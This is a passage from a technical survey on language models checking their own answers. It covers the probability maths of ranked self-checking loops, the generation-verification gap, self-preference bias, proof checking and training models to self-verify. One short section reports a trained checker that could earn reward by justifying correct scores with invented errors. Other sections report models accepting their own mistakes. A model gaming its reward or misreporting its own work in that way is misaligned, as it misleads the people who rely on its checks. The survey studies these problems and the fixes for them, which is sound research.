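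Stopping early costs no accuracy here. In descending order, the first answer that passes is also the most likely of all the answers that would pass, so the program would return the same one if it checked all three. Checking in random order and stopping at the first pass is equivalent to choosing at random among the answers that pass, which would be right 65.7% of the time at α = 0.3. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, uses this equivalence to work out the success rate for N unranked candidates that are each right with probability p:

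[pβ / s] × [1 − (1 − s)ᴺ], where s = pβ + (1 − p)α.

The first factor is Lu and colleagues' formula for the share of accepted answers that are right, and the second is the chance that the checker accepts at least one. With p = 0.3, β = 0.9 and α = 0.3, the success rate is 27% for one candidate and 48% for three, and it approaches the earlier figure of 56% as N grows. A single checked candidate does worse than an unchecked one, which is right 30% of the time, because the program returns nothing after a rejection. Returning a default answer instead prevents this loss. Iyengar found the same loss with a coding agent on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, where filtering a single attempt through a language-model check lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%.

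Descending order can lose its advantage if the checker is more likely to accept some wrong answers than others. A model that made a mistake confidently may well accept the same mistake when it checks. Suppose it would accept A 80% of the time if A were wrong, but B or C only 30% of the time. Descending order is then right 52.9% of the time and ascending order 59.0%. By the swap argument, the best order is now descending order of pᵢ/αᵢ, where αᵢ is the chance of accepting answer i if it is wrong. Here that order is B, C, A, which is right 61.7% of the time. αᵢ would rarely be available for each answer, but the calculation shows that accurate confidence scores alone don't justify the usual order.

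### When a rejection should change the answer

A rejection lowers the probability that the top answer is right, but the answer may still be the best available. If A is right, the checker rejects it with probability 1 − β. If B is right, it rejects A with probability 1 − α. After A fails, the odds of A against B are therefore p₁(1 − β) to p₂(1 − α), and returning B instead pays only if

p₂(1 − α) > p₁(1 − β).

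In the running example, with β = 0.9 and α = 0.3, this is 0.21 against 0.05, so B is the better choice. But if A has a probability of 0.9 and B has 0.05, the comparison is 0.035 against 0.09, and the rule fails. After the rejection, A still has a 56% chance of being right, while B has 22%.

The loop doesn't return B straight away, though. It checks B first, and an acceptance is further evidence in B's favour. The condition for returning B after both verdicts is

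p₂(1 − α)β > p₁(1 − β)α,

which is 0.0315 against 0.027, so B is now slightly ahead. A starts with a lead of 18 to 1. Its rejection cuts that lead by a factor of (1 − α)/(1 − β), or 7, and B's acceptance cuts it by β/α, or 3. Any lead above 21 to 1 would survive both verdicts, and the loop would then be wrong to switch.

Checking the top answer gains little when it is this likely. If A and B are the only candidates and A is the default, the loop is right 90.45% of the time, compared with 90% for returning A unchecked. If the model accepts right answers 80% of the time instead of 90%, the loop's accuracy drops to 87.4%, so a small error in estimating β is enough to turn the gain into a loss.

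Many checkers give a score instead of a yes or no, so a program can accept a response, reject it or send it to a more demanding check. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) study this setup in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*. They prove that if the first check's score is calibrated, the best policy is to accept responses that score above an upper threshold, reject those below a lower one and run the more demanding check on the rest. For example, if a wrong decision counts four times as much as running that check, the thresholds are 0.75 and 0.25.

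Kiyani and colleagues assume the resource-intensive check is always correct. A model checking itself has no such check, so it can't resolve doubtful cases that way. It could still treat a middling score as inconclusive and keep the original ranking.

### Deciding whether to check at all

Because each check uses resources, it is sometimes best to return the top answer unchecked. Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) analyse this choice in *Calibrate-Then-Act* using a version of Pandora's Box, a classic search problem. One of several boxes contains a prize worth 1, and the player knows the probability that each box contains it. At each step, the player either checks a box, which multiplies the final reward by a discount γ between 0 and 1, or commits to a box and ends the game. The boxes represent candidate answers, and the checks are always right.

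The optimal policy comes from working backwards. With one box left, the game is worth 1, because the prize must be there. With more boxes, let q be the probability of the most likely one. Committing to it is worth q, and checking it is worth

γ[q + (1 − q)V],

where V is the value of the game once that box is out. The player takes the better of the two.

In the running example with γ = 0.8, ruling out A raises the probabilities of B and C to 0.6 and 0.4. Committing to B is then worth 0.6, while checking it is worth 0.8 because the player then knows the right answer whatever the result. So V is 0.8, and checking A at the start is worth 0.8 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.72, compared with 0.5 for committing to A immediately. With γ = 0.6, checking A is worth only 0.48, so the player should commit to A without checking.

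That last case conflicts with the shorter rule in Ding and colleagues' main text, which is to commit if the top probability exceeds γ and to check otherwise. A's probability of 0.5 is below the γ of 0.6, so the rule calls for a check, but committing is better. The short rule is correct when two boxes are left, but with more boxes it can call for a check when committing is better. The full calculation in their appendix gives the right policy.

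Qwen3-8B played the game on 100 three-box problems. It followed the optimal policy 94% of the time when it had the probabilities and could reason before acting, 23% without the probabilities, and 20% with the probabilities but no reasoning.

For real questions, the probabilities have to be estimated, and a model's own estimates can be far off. On PopQA, a set of questions about little-known facts, the average gap between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy was 0.618. A correction fitted to separate questions reduced it to 0.029. Calibration matters more for deciding whether a check is worth running than for ordering the candidates, because that decision depends on the actual probabilities.

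Exact checks also make checking look more valuable than it is for a model judging itself. In the game, a box that fails a check is ruled out, and one that passes is certain to be right. If the program can make one exact check of A before choosing, it chooses correctly 80% of the time in the running example, so the check is worthwhile if γ is above 0.5/0.8, or 0.63. With β = 0.9 and α = 0.3, it chooses correctly 66% of the time, and γ must be above 0.76. With α = 0.8, it chooses correctly 51% of the time, and γ must be above 0.98, so the check is worthwhile only if the penalty for checking is tiny.

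### Deciding when to sample again

Dughmi and colleagues work out when the program should sample new candidates after a few rejections instead of continuing down the list. In their setting, generating and scoring each new candidate uses c_s units of resources, each check uses c_v, and a candidate with score r is right with probability h(r).

Let J be the expected cost of a search that starts from nothing. If the program discards a candidate, it still faces a cost of J. If it checks the candidate, it pays c_v and faces J again only if the check fails, which has probability 1 − h. Checking is therefore worthwhile when hJ is at least c_v, or equivalently when h is at least the threshold τ = c_v/J. The threshold is the solution of

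c_v · E[max(h(R) − τ, 0)] = τ · c_s,

where R is the score of a random candidate and E denotes the average.

Suppose a check takes 10 units of compute and a sample takes 1. Half of all candidates score high and are right 50% of the time, and the other half score low and are right 10% of the time. The equation becomes 5(0.5 − τ) = τ, so τ is about 0.42. The program should therefore check only the high scorers and replace the low scorers with new samples, which takes 24 units on average. Checking every candidate would take 36.7. The basic loop works through all of a fixed set of samples, so it can waste checks on unlikely answers.

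In practice the program doesn't know h or how often each score occurs. Dughmi and colleagues propose an algorithm that works in rounds with growing budgets:

1. Sample new candidates and add them to the unchecked ones from earlier rounds.
2. Rank the whole pool by score.
3. Check candidates from the top until one passes or the round's budget for checks runs out.
4. If none passes, start another round with a larger budget.

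The guarantee assumes that a higher-scored answer is never less likely to be right. The expected compute is then at most 154 times that of the best policy that knows h. This factor is too large to predict actual compute use, but it applies to easy and hard questions alike, so easy questions still take relatively little compute. Some assumption of this kind is provably necessary. Without one, the right answer could be anywhere in the ranking, and the worst-case ratio can grow with the compute a check takes relative to a sample.

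The algorithm did much better than its guarantee in tests on HMMT mathematics problems and LiveCodeBench programming problems. It solved every problem that had a correct candidate. The smallest fixed budget that did the same used 2.9 times as much compute in mathematics and 5.5 times as much in programming. The best fixed budgets with the same average compute as the algorithm succeeded in 74.4% of mathematics trials and 88.0% of programming trials.

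The assumption about scores seems reasonable for programming, where the average within-problem AUROC was 0.865. For mathematics it was only 0.597, and the score did no better than chance on about 30% of the problems, so the assumption probably fails on some of them. The assumption also fails for vote share whenever a wrong answer has the most votes.

These experiments checked candidates exactly, against published answers or by running hidden tests, and left out problems with no right candidate, which removed 33 of the 60 mathematics problems. A model that checks itself can't leave such problems out. An exact checker would reject every candidate, but a checker that accepts each wrong answer with probability α = 0.3 has a 66% chance of accepting at least one of three and a 97% chance of accepting at least one of ten. If the program keeps sampling until a candidate passes, it will almost certainly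 return a wrong answer. A self-checking loop therefore needs a limit on how many candidates it tries.

### Checking the claims inside answers

Some answers are easier to check in parts. In *Best-of-Evidence*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026) study questions about medical images. The program may have no reliable way to check a whole answer, but it can check a claim such as which organ the image shows. It lists the claims that appear in the candidates and records whether each candidate agrees with a claim, contradicts it or doesn't address it. One check can then raise some candidates' scores and lower others'.

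The program next runs the check with the highest *value of information* per unit of compute. A check's value of information is the program's expected chance of being right if it returns the best candidate after the check, minus its chance of being right if it stops now.

The same calculation works for whole answers. In the running example, with β = 0.9 and α = 0.3, returning A immediately is right 50% of the time. Checking A first raises that to 66%, checking B first to 62%, and checking C first to 53%, so the rule agrees with descending order. When A has a probability of 0.9 and B has 0.05, no single verdict would change the answer, so every check has a value of zero and the rule would stop. But rejecting A and then accepting B would change the answer. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that looking only one check ahead can miss useful combinations of checks.

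The most striking theoretical result assumes that every check is correct. If 64 candidates cover every combination of six yes-or-no claims, checking the six claims identifies the right candidate, while checking whole candidates takes 60 checks to reach a 95% success rate. If each claim check were right only 90% of the time, all six would be right 53% of the time.

The practical method allows for unreliable checks by giving each type of check a number κ for how well its verdicts separate right candidates from wrong ones. Each verdict multiplies or divides a candidate's odds by κ/(1 − κ). A κ of 0.5 leaves the odds unchanged, and a κ below 0.5 reverses the verdict's effect. The ordinary claim checks had values of only 0.50 to 0.54, even though the judge was a larger model than the one that wrote the answers. At 0.54, a verdict changes the odds by a factor of 1.17.

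Across four sets of medical questions, with 16 candidates per question, the method beat majority voting by only 0.26 to 0.58 points, and the 95% confidence interval excluded zero on two of the four sets. Zhang and colleagues also prove that the gain in the expected quality of a single selected answer cannot exceed √(I/2), where I is the information, in nats, that the checks add about which candidates are right. At 0.02 nats, the limit is 10 percentage points. If a model's self-check only repeats the confidence that already determined the ranking, I is zero and the check cannot help.

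### Deciding how far down the list to go

A program can use questions with known answers to set a limit on how many candidates to consider. *Conformal Prediction under Partial Verification* starts from the first acceptable rank κᵢ in each of n such calibration questions (a different use of κ from the one above). If the program can tolerate missing every acceptable candidate with probability δ, it computes

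k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − δ)⌉

and takes the kth smallest of the ranks as its depth q, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For a new question from the same source, the top q candidates then include an acceptable one with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that the pool contains one at all.

Suppose there are five calibration questions and δ is one third, so k is 4. Four questions have first acceptable ranks of 1, 2, 2 and 2, and the fifth takes ten checks to resolve. The fourth smallest rank is 2. Completing all five searches takes 17 checks, but the program can stop sooner if it checks the top candidate for every question before moving on to the second. After five checks at rank 1 and four at rank 2, four questions have an acceptable candidate. Nothing further down the fifth list can change the result, so nine checks are enough. In the main experiments, this method needed 15% to 82% fewer calibration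 checks than working through the questions one at a time with the same stopping test.

The depths can be large. When a separate scoring model ranked 256 candidates per problem from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 500 MATH problems, a target of 80% required an average depth of 17, and a target of 90% required 105. Many of those candidates would share a final answer, so grouping them would shorten the list, but the last few right answers can still be far down the list.

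The guarantee assumes that every calibration verdict is correct. If the model supplied the verdicts itself, a wrong acceptance near the top of a list would make the first acceptable rank look too small. With β = 0.9, α = 0.3 and top answers that are right half the time, the model would accept 60% of them, and the chosen depth could be too shallow. An answer key for the calibration questions avoids this problem, and the model can then check its own answers to new questions without affecting the depth. But the guarantee covers only whether the top q candidates include a right answer. The model still has to pick it out, and mistakes at that step can make the final accuracy much lower than 1 − δ.

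## Whether a model can judge its own answers

People often expect a model to judge its own answers well because checking an answer seems easier than finding one. For example, confirming that no row, column or box in a finished Sudoku repeats a digit takes much less time than filling in the blanks. For computer programs, the time to solve a Sudoku appears to grow exponentially with the size of the grid, while the time to check a solution grows far more slowly.

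A language model checks an answer by reading it and writing a verdict, not by running a checking program. It uses the same knowledge and skills that produced the answer, so if it lacks a fact or misunderstands a rule, it can make a mistake and then miss it for the same reason. Whether checking is easier than answering depends on the task and the model.

### The generation-verification gap

*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines the *generation-verification gap* as the accuracy of the answers that pass a check minus the accuracy of all the answers. In its example, a model is asked five times how much a babysitter on $12 an hour earns in 50 minutes, and three of its answers are right. Two of the right answers and one of the wrong ones pass the check. Accuracy therefore rises from 60% to 66.7%, a gap of 6.7 percentage points.

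For a single question, subtracting p from the earlier formula for the share of accepted answers that are right gives a gap of

p(1 − p)(β − α) / [α + p(β − α)].

With β = 0.9 and α = 0.3, the gap falls from 26 points at p = 0.3 to 6 points at p = 0.9, where most answers are already right.

Song and colleagues therefore also use a *relative gap*, which divides the gap by the room for improvement, 1 − p. In the babysitting example it is 6.7/40, or 17%. This measure has the opposite problem, because it rises with p when β and α stay the same, from 38% at p = 0.3 to 64% at p = 0.9. A stronger solver can therefore have a smaller gap but a larger relative gap than a weaker one, even if the checker's error rates are the same.

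### Arithmetic, puzzles and facts

Song and colleagues measured the gap in base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. They sampled 128 answers per question and checked each answer once. On GSM8K and MATH, the smallest models gained nothing from most ways of checking. Medium and large models gained consistently when they wrote out their reasoning before the verdict. Using the probability of the word "Correct" as the score was less reliable, and sometimes gave no gain even for models with 14 or 32 billion parameters.

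The table shows the gap in percentage points for Qwen-2 models on GSM8K. The checker reasons and then rates each answer from 1 to 10. The self-checks are on the diagonal from top left to bottom right.

| Solver | 0.5B checks | 1.5B checks | 7B checks | 72B checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.6 | 2.4 | 5.1 | 21.6 |
| 1.5B | 0.1 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 15.1 |
| 7B | −1.4 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 5.3 |
| 72B | −3.1 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 2.3 |

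The 72-billion-parameter model adds 21.6 points when it checks the smallest model's answers but only 2.3 when it checks its own. Its own answers leave less room for improvement, and Song and colleagues also think a stronger model's mistakes are harder to detect. They used the score cut-offs that worked best, so the small gains may be slightly overstated.

The relative gap from this method rose with pre-training compute, and Song and colleagues conjecture that it grows linearly with the logarithm of that compute. The absolute gap showed no such trend. The rise in the relative gap does not by itself show that larger models check better, because they solve more questions and the relative gap rises with p even if β and α stay fixed. But if a stronger model's mistakes are harder to detect, its checking has to improve to keep β and α steady.

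Results on Sudoku differed sharply by model, even though puzzles with explicit rules should suit checking best. The largest Qwen-2 model solved 8.8% of 288 four-by-four puzzles and had a gap of 17.0 points, so about a quarter of the solutions it accepted were right. The 7-billion-parameter version solved 2.1% and had no gap. After seeing these results, Song and colleagues suggested that models see plenty of checked mathematics in training but little checked Sudoku. Whether or not that is the reason, the results still show that explicit rules help only if the model can apply them reliably.

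Earlier experiments by Kaya Stechly and colleagues, cited in *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), had less encouraging results. In 2023 and 2024, Stechly's team had GPT-4 colour graphs, solve arithmetic puzzles and write plans, and then criticize its own attempts. Checking a coloured graph only requires confirming that no two connected points share a colour, but GPT-4's self-criticism made its results worse, while an exact checking program made them better. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so these results are mainly a warning against assuming that a model can do a check just because the check is simple.

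Some calculations have no obvious shortcut for checking the result. Lu and colleagues give the example of multiplying two matrices, where checking the product seems to require doing the multiplication again. A program can test whether AB = C faster by multiplying both sides by a random vector, and a few repeats will catch almost any error. But a model would have to know this method and carry it out without mistakes.

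Factual questions look even less promising, because checking an answer can't supply a fact the model lacks, such as who wrote a novel. Song and colleagues found gaps of less than one point on 3,610 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. The Qwen-2 models answered between 6.5% and 41.5% of them correctly, which left plenty of room for improvement.

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (*The Future of Facts*, 2026) report a more hopeful result with newer models. They asked GPT 5.4 for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013, and it was right half the time. When they gave it scores to check, it accepted 80% of the right ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. If the model checked its own answers with the same error rates, 87% of the answers it accepted would be right.

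But Davidson and colleagues supplied the wrong scores themselves. A model considered its own wrong answers likely when it gave them, so it would probably accept more of them. If it accepted 60% of them, only 57% of the accepted answers would be right. Another of their tests supports this concern. They asked models which song held a given place in the American music charts in a given week. Models were more likely to reject a random song from the top ten than one that held the same place a week earlier or later.

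Davidson and colleagues taught eight open models invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease, and the results suggest where such errors come from. The models learned to recognize a right answer before they could produce it, which explains how a gap between the two abilities can arise for facts. When further training replaced an answer with a new one, the models gave the new answer but still accepted both the old and the new as correct. A self-check could therefore approve an outdated answer. Extra reasoning didn't improve overall checking of real facts in the GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models, and it made the GPT 5.4 models more likely to accept both right and wrong statements.

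*Mind the Gap* is closer to the ranked loop because its models checked their own answers, but those models are much older. Lu and colleagues found a similar division between tasks, with larger gains from checking on school and competition mathematics, Sudoku and logic puzzles than on general or scientific knowledge. When models checked their own answers, the gains were small on every task.

### Self-checks and checks by other models

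Lu and colleagues (2025) provide the broadest comparison of self-checking with checking by other models. They tested 37 open models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 series, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The nine tasks ranged from Sudoku and AIME problems to multiple-choice questions on science and social science. Each checker received the question and a proposed answer, reasoned about the answer and then gave a verdict.

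Lu and colleagues define *verifier gain* as the share of accepted answers that are right minus the solver's accuracy. It resembles the generation-verification gap but pools the accepted answers to all the questions in a task, so part of the gain can come from accepting more answers to easy questions than to hard ones. Across 144 pairs of solver and checker, the correlation between verifier gain and the results of actual resampling grew stronger as the limit rose from three attempts to ten. Verifier gain is therefore a reasonable guide to which pairs work better, but it may overstate how much they gain.

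Models gained least from checking their own answers, somewhat more from checking those of other models in the same family, and most from checking those of models in other families. Better solvers did not gain more from self-checks. Their false-acceptance rate was higher than that of weaker solvers when they checked their own answers or those of models in the same family, and slightly lower when they checked answers from other families.

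The gains from self-checking were close to zero for Qwen3 and the DeepSeek models, the strongest in the study, and small for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. Lu and colleagues suggest that the newer models already check their work as they solve, so a separate check would mostly repeat it. Phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" appear in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1% to 2% for the older families. This explanation is plausible, but the four families differ in too many ways for the comparison to establish the cause.

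The study also compared Qwen models before and after training for reasoning. The training raised average solving accuracy by 8.2 points for Qwen2.5 and 35.4 points for Qwen3. It also made the models reject fewer of their own right answers but accept more of their wrong ones, and it reduced their gain from self-checks.

*Self-preference* is a model's tendency to judge its own answers more favourably than equally good answers from others. To look for its cause, Lu and colleagues measured how similar different models' solutions were. Checkers accepted more of a solver's wrong answers when the solver's answers were more like their own. Between model families, greater similarity also went with smaller gains from checking. Within families, the gains were too small to show a clear pattern.

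The way the comparison averages results probably exaggerates the advantage of using a verifier from another family. When a strong model checks itself, the solver is strong, but many of the solvers it checks in other families are weak. Weak solvers leave more room for improvement and make mistakes that are easier to find. The GSM8K table shows how much the solver's strength can matter even within one family. Solver strength could also distort the measured effect of similarity, since strong models may resemble each other. A cleaner test would give one model's answers both to that model and to an equally capable model from another family.

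Another model's verdict is also less independent than it may seem. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) cites a finding that nine leading models make such strongly correlated errors that their votes are worth only about two independent ones. It also cites a model-based checker that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and 83.8% of right ones on a set of MATH problems, rates close to those in the running example. Checkers often lean towards acceptance, but one specialized mathematics scorer accepted only 2.0% of deliberately corrupted solutions and rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

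Newer models still make systematic errors when judging their own work. In *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3.5-4B and GPT-OSS-20B rank their own solutions. More computation made the rankings steadier, but the models consistently ranked some wrong solutions above correct ones.

### Checking long proofs

A proof has no short final answer to compare, and one unjustified step can invalidate it. *Hard2Verify* tests whether models can find such steps. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, all released in 2025, wrote solutions to 80 recent olympiad and university competition problems. Pandit and colleagues removed unsuitable responses, which left 200 solutions containing 1,860 steps. Mathematicians spent more than 500 hours marking the steps and counted any step that relied on an earlier error as wrong.

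The same three models then acted as checkers. The true-positive rate in the table is the true-acceptance rate β, and the true-negative rate is the share of wrong steps that the checker rejects, or 1 − α. A solution counts as right only if every step is right. Each figure covers solutions from all three models, so none is a self-check rate.

| Checker | True-positive rate, steps | True-negative rate, steps | Right solutions accepted | Flawed solutions rejected |
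|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4% | 78.7% | 36 of 42 | 148 of 158 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2% | 78.6% | 34 of 42 | 143 of 158 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5% | 43.7% | 41 of 42 | 93 of 158 |

Only 21% of the solutions were right. Of those that GPT-5 accepted, 78% were right, compared with 69% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 39% for Claude Sonnet 4. The best checkers were therefore useful for filtering this mixed set. But they may have succeeded partly by recognizing weak solutions from Claude Sonnet 4, which got only four out of 72 fully correct. Choosing among several attempts by one model could be harder.

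When checking solutions, the models somewhat favoured their own correct work. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 92.9% of the correct steps in its own solutions and 85.1% of those in GPT-5's. GPT-5 also accepted more correct steps when the solution was its own, but its rates varied less. Taken alone, this preference helps, because the model wrongly rejects fewer steps.

A model's bias toward its own answers is harmful when it leads the model to accept its own mistakes, but the evidence that this happens is less clear. Gemini 2.5 Pro had its lowest true-negative rate on its own solutions. GPT-5's rate was also lowest on Gemini's solutions, not its own, so Gemini's errors may be hard to spot. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted most steps no matter which model wrote them, and it struggled to find errors in the stronger models' solutions.

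Pandit and colleagues also report that the three models judged a larger share of their own steps correctly than they wrote correctly. They take this as a sign that checking is easier than solving. But this is a weak test, because a checker that accepts every step already matches the solver's accuracy. If 58% of the steps in a solution are right, that checker judges 58% of them correctly.

Many weaker checkers came close to accepting every step, right or wrong. Llama 3.3 70B accepted 98.4% of right steps and 89.9% of wrong ones. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim but proved it for only one input. Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance, accepted the step without mentioning the missing proof.

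A checker can also reject a flawed solution for the wrong reason. In tests by Pandit and colleagues, GPT-5 rejected 93.7% of flawed solutions, but when asked for the first wrong step, it found that step in 62.7% of them. This doesn't directly affect the ranked loop, which uses only the verdict, but a model that tries to repair its answer needs to know where the error is.

Later measurements include models from 2026, but they don't measure self-checks separately. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four open models on olympiad proofs that experts had graded. Balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of correct proofs accepted and flawed proofs rejected) ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5 scored 89.7% by the same measure in *Hard2Verify*, but on different proofs,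 so the two results don't show whether checking has improved.

The wording of the grading prompt had a large effect. One prompt that required strict step-by-step grading lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3 points, mainly because the model rejected many correct proofs. A model's α and β therefore depend on the prompt, and anyone who uses the ranked loop needs to measure both rates with the same prompt and kind of question that the loop will use.

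According to Naik and colleagues, a checker commonly misses an error either by repeating the flawed reasoning and approving it or by supplying a missing argument itself and treating the proof as complete. Both seem likely in self-checks, because a model that skipped a step while writing can easily fill it in while reading. One of their prompts uses this tendency by asking the checker to repair the proof and then reject it if the repair was substantial. However, prompts designed to find errors could be too strict for general use, and wrongly rejected up to 37.3% of correct proofs.

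### Training a model to check its own work

Training on a model's own verdicts has limited value. Song and colleagues trained Qwen-1.5 models on the GSM8K answers that had passed the models' own checks. The generation-verification gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for models of different sizes. In the 7-billion-parameter model they examined, pass@k improved for small k but fell for large k. The training reduced the variety of answers, possibly because the model rejected rare correct ones.

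An answer key provides new information. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) used one to train two versions of each of three small Qwen2.5 models on mathematics. One version earned rewards only for solving problems, and the other only for judging its own solutions correctly. Half of the solutions it judged were correct, so accepting all of them would earn only half the possible reward.

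The table shows how accurately each version judged solutions from another model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1.

| Size | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that when a model learns to solve problems better, its self-checking does not improve to match. The results for the two smaller models fit that conclusion, but the largest model's checking improved by 4.4 points after it learned to solve, almost as much as the 5.0 points it gained from learning to check. The effect may therefore depend on size. The figures also measure how well a model checks another model's work rather than its own, and results from three small models can't establish what happens in much larger ones.

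Learning to check did carry over to solving. The models trained to check solved an average of 21.7%, 29.5% and 38.4% of problems across six benchmarks, from smallest to largest, compared with 20.2%, 28.5% and 38.9% for the models trained to solve. The largest model also used about a quarter as many tokens after learning to check. However, some individual scores fell, including the largest model's score on AIME 2025, which dropped from 18.1% to 11.7%.

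The models trained to solve problems were fairly easy to match, at least at the smallest size. With majority voting, this training raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy by only 1.0 to 2.0 points on three of four benchmarks. On the fourth, AIME 2025, the trained model failed to solve the only problem that the untrained model had got right.

Training the smallest model to check answers also made its verdicts more useful for choosing among them. Chen and colleagues combined the verdicts with a majority vote. Before the training, adding the verdicts made almost no difference on three benchmarks and lowered accuracy by 3.6 points on Minerva. After the training, adding them produced small gains of 1.2 points on MATH, 1.4 points on OlympiadBench and one problem on AIME 2025, and made no difference on Minerva.

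Alternating between training to solve and training to check raised average solving accuracy to 22.7%, 29.4% and 40.3%, which is 0.9 to 2.5 points higher than training only to solve. Practice at checking therefore seems worth including even when the only goal is better solving.

*DeepSeekMath-V2* applies this idea on a much larger scale. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) found that their proof-writing model tended to rate its own proofs as correct even when a separate trained checker easily found flaws. They trained the checker on proofs that experts had scored 1 if complete, 0.5 if sound with minor gaps and 0 if fundamentally flawed, and rewarded it more the closer its score was to the expert's.

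The checker could earn this reward by giving a flawed proof the right score, even if it justified the score with an invented error. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second checker to judge whether the reported errors were real and justified the score. Including its judgement in the reward raised the average quality of the first checker's explanations from 0.85 to 0.96, as measured by the second checker, without reducing the accuracy of the scores.

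The proof writer then had to produce a proof followed by an assessment of it. Leaving aside a factor for correct formatting, its reward was

R = 0.76s + 0.24(1 − |s′ − s|)m,

where s is the checker's score for the proof, s′ is the score the writer gives itself, and m is the quality of the self-assessment. A fundamentally flawed proof earns nothing if the writer gives it a perfect score, but it earns 0.24 if the writer identifies the flaws accurately. A perfect proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. Honesty about a failure therefore pays, but much less than a correct proof does.

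After this training, the model could pick out its better proofs. Shao and colleagues ran 32 attempts at each of 31 problems from the shortlist for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. The proofs the model scored highest were much better than its average proof. However, the project's own final checker judged the proofs, and the model had learned to imitate this kind of checker, so the result would not reveal errors that both missed.

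Grading by human experts provides stronger evidence. In a search that used far more computation, the model revised a pool of proofs for each problem until one passed 64 of its own checks or the search reached 16 rounds. It fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. On the problems it did not fully solve, it usually identified real flaws in its proofs.

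Passing 64 checks is a demanding test only if the checks are independent. A flawed proof with a 95% chance of passing each independent check would pass all 64 about 4% of the time, but a proof with a flaw the model never detects would pass every time. Only four of the 24 problems across the olympiad, the Putnam and a Chinese competition were left without a complete proof, which is too few to estimate how often a proof with such a flaw passes.

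## What a check adds to the confidence ranking

The ranked loop has a confidence score for every answer before it runs any checks. A check can improve the result only if its verdict helps separate right answers from wrong ones with the same score. A checker's overall accuracy doesn't show whether its verdicts do this.

Suppose the checker accepts any answer whose confidence is above a fixed level and rejects the rest. Its decisions then add no new information, because they depend only on the confidence already used to rank the answers.

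| | Top answer right | Top answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| High confidence, accepted | 72 | 8 |
| Low confidence, rejected | 4 | 16 |

The verdict is correct for 88 of the 100 top answers. β is 72/76, or 95%, α is 8/24, or 33%, and 90% of the accepted answers are right. Yet the loop gains nothing from the check. It returns the top answer for the 80 questions in the first row. For the other 20, the lower-ranked answers have no more confidence than the top one, so the checker rejects them all and the loop returns its default. If the default is the top answer, the loop is right 76 times, the same as without a check. A program could also withhold the 20 doubtful answers using the confidence score alone.

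A checker with the same two rates but errors unrelated to confidence would reject about five of the eight confident mistakes and about four of the 72 confident right answers. The loop could then try other answers, and the break-even rule would determine whether switching helped. The rates that matter are therefore β and α among answers of equal confidence. In the table, both are 100% in the first row and 0% in the second, so the verdict never changes the odds that an answer in either row is right.

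### The probability of "True"

Most tests of self-checking as a confidence score use *P(True)*, the probability that a model gives to "True" when asked if its answer is correct. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, introduced it. The model sees the question, a proposed answer and the options "True" and "False", and a program reads the probabilities of its next token. Later studies usually rescale the two so that they add up to 1:

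P(True) = p("True") / [p("True") + p("False")].

A cut-off such as 0.5 turns the score into a yes-or-no verdict.

Kadavath and colleagues tested models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters on trivia, arithmetic, word problems and programming. Answers to which the largest model gave a P(True) above 0.5 were far more likely to be right than its answers overall. But without worked examples in the prompt, most scores were close to 0.5 and poorly calibrated. Adding examples mainly improved the calibration, not the ranking of right answers above wrong ones.

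Answers from smaller models were also easier for models of every size to judge. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own answers may lie close to its boundary between true and false, or that the model may be overconfident about them. Either explanation would make P(True) overlap with the confidence score. Showing the model five of its samples before asking about one of them helped on short-answer questions, but less on word problems and programs. The check can therefore use the alternative answers, which the likelihood of a single candidate leaves out.

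### The argument from shared errors

A check may add little new information because the model relies on the same knowledge when it answers and when it checks. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) makes this more precise by giving each wrong answer its own false-acceptance rate, α. Two checkers can both have an average α of 0.3, even if one accepts each wrong answer 30% of the time and the other always accepts the same 30% of wrong answers. If those are the model's most confident mistakes, the second checker does not help the ranked loop.

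Testing this requires the model's own errors, because invented ones, like the basketball scores, can be too easy to spot. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), a model given wrong answers it had not produced changed 75% of the plausible ones and 99% of the unrelated ones. But a high false-acceptance rate doesn't prove that errors are shared, because a lenient checker may accept many wrong answers no matter which model wrote them (*Verification Mirage*, 2026).

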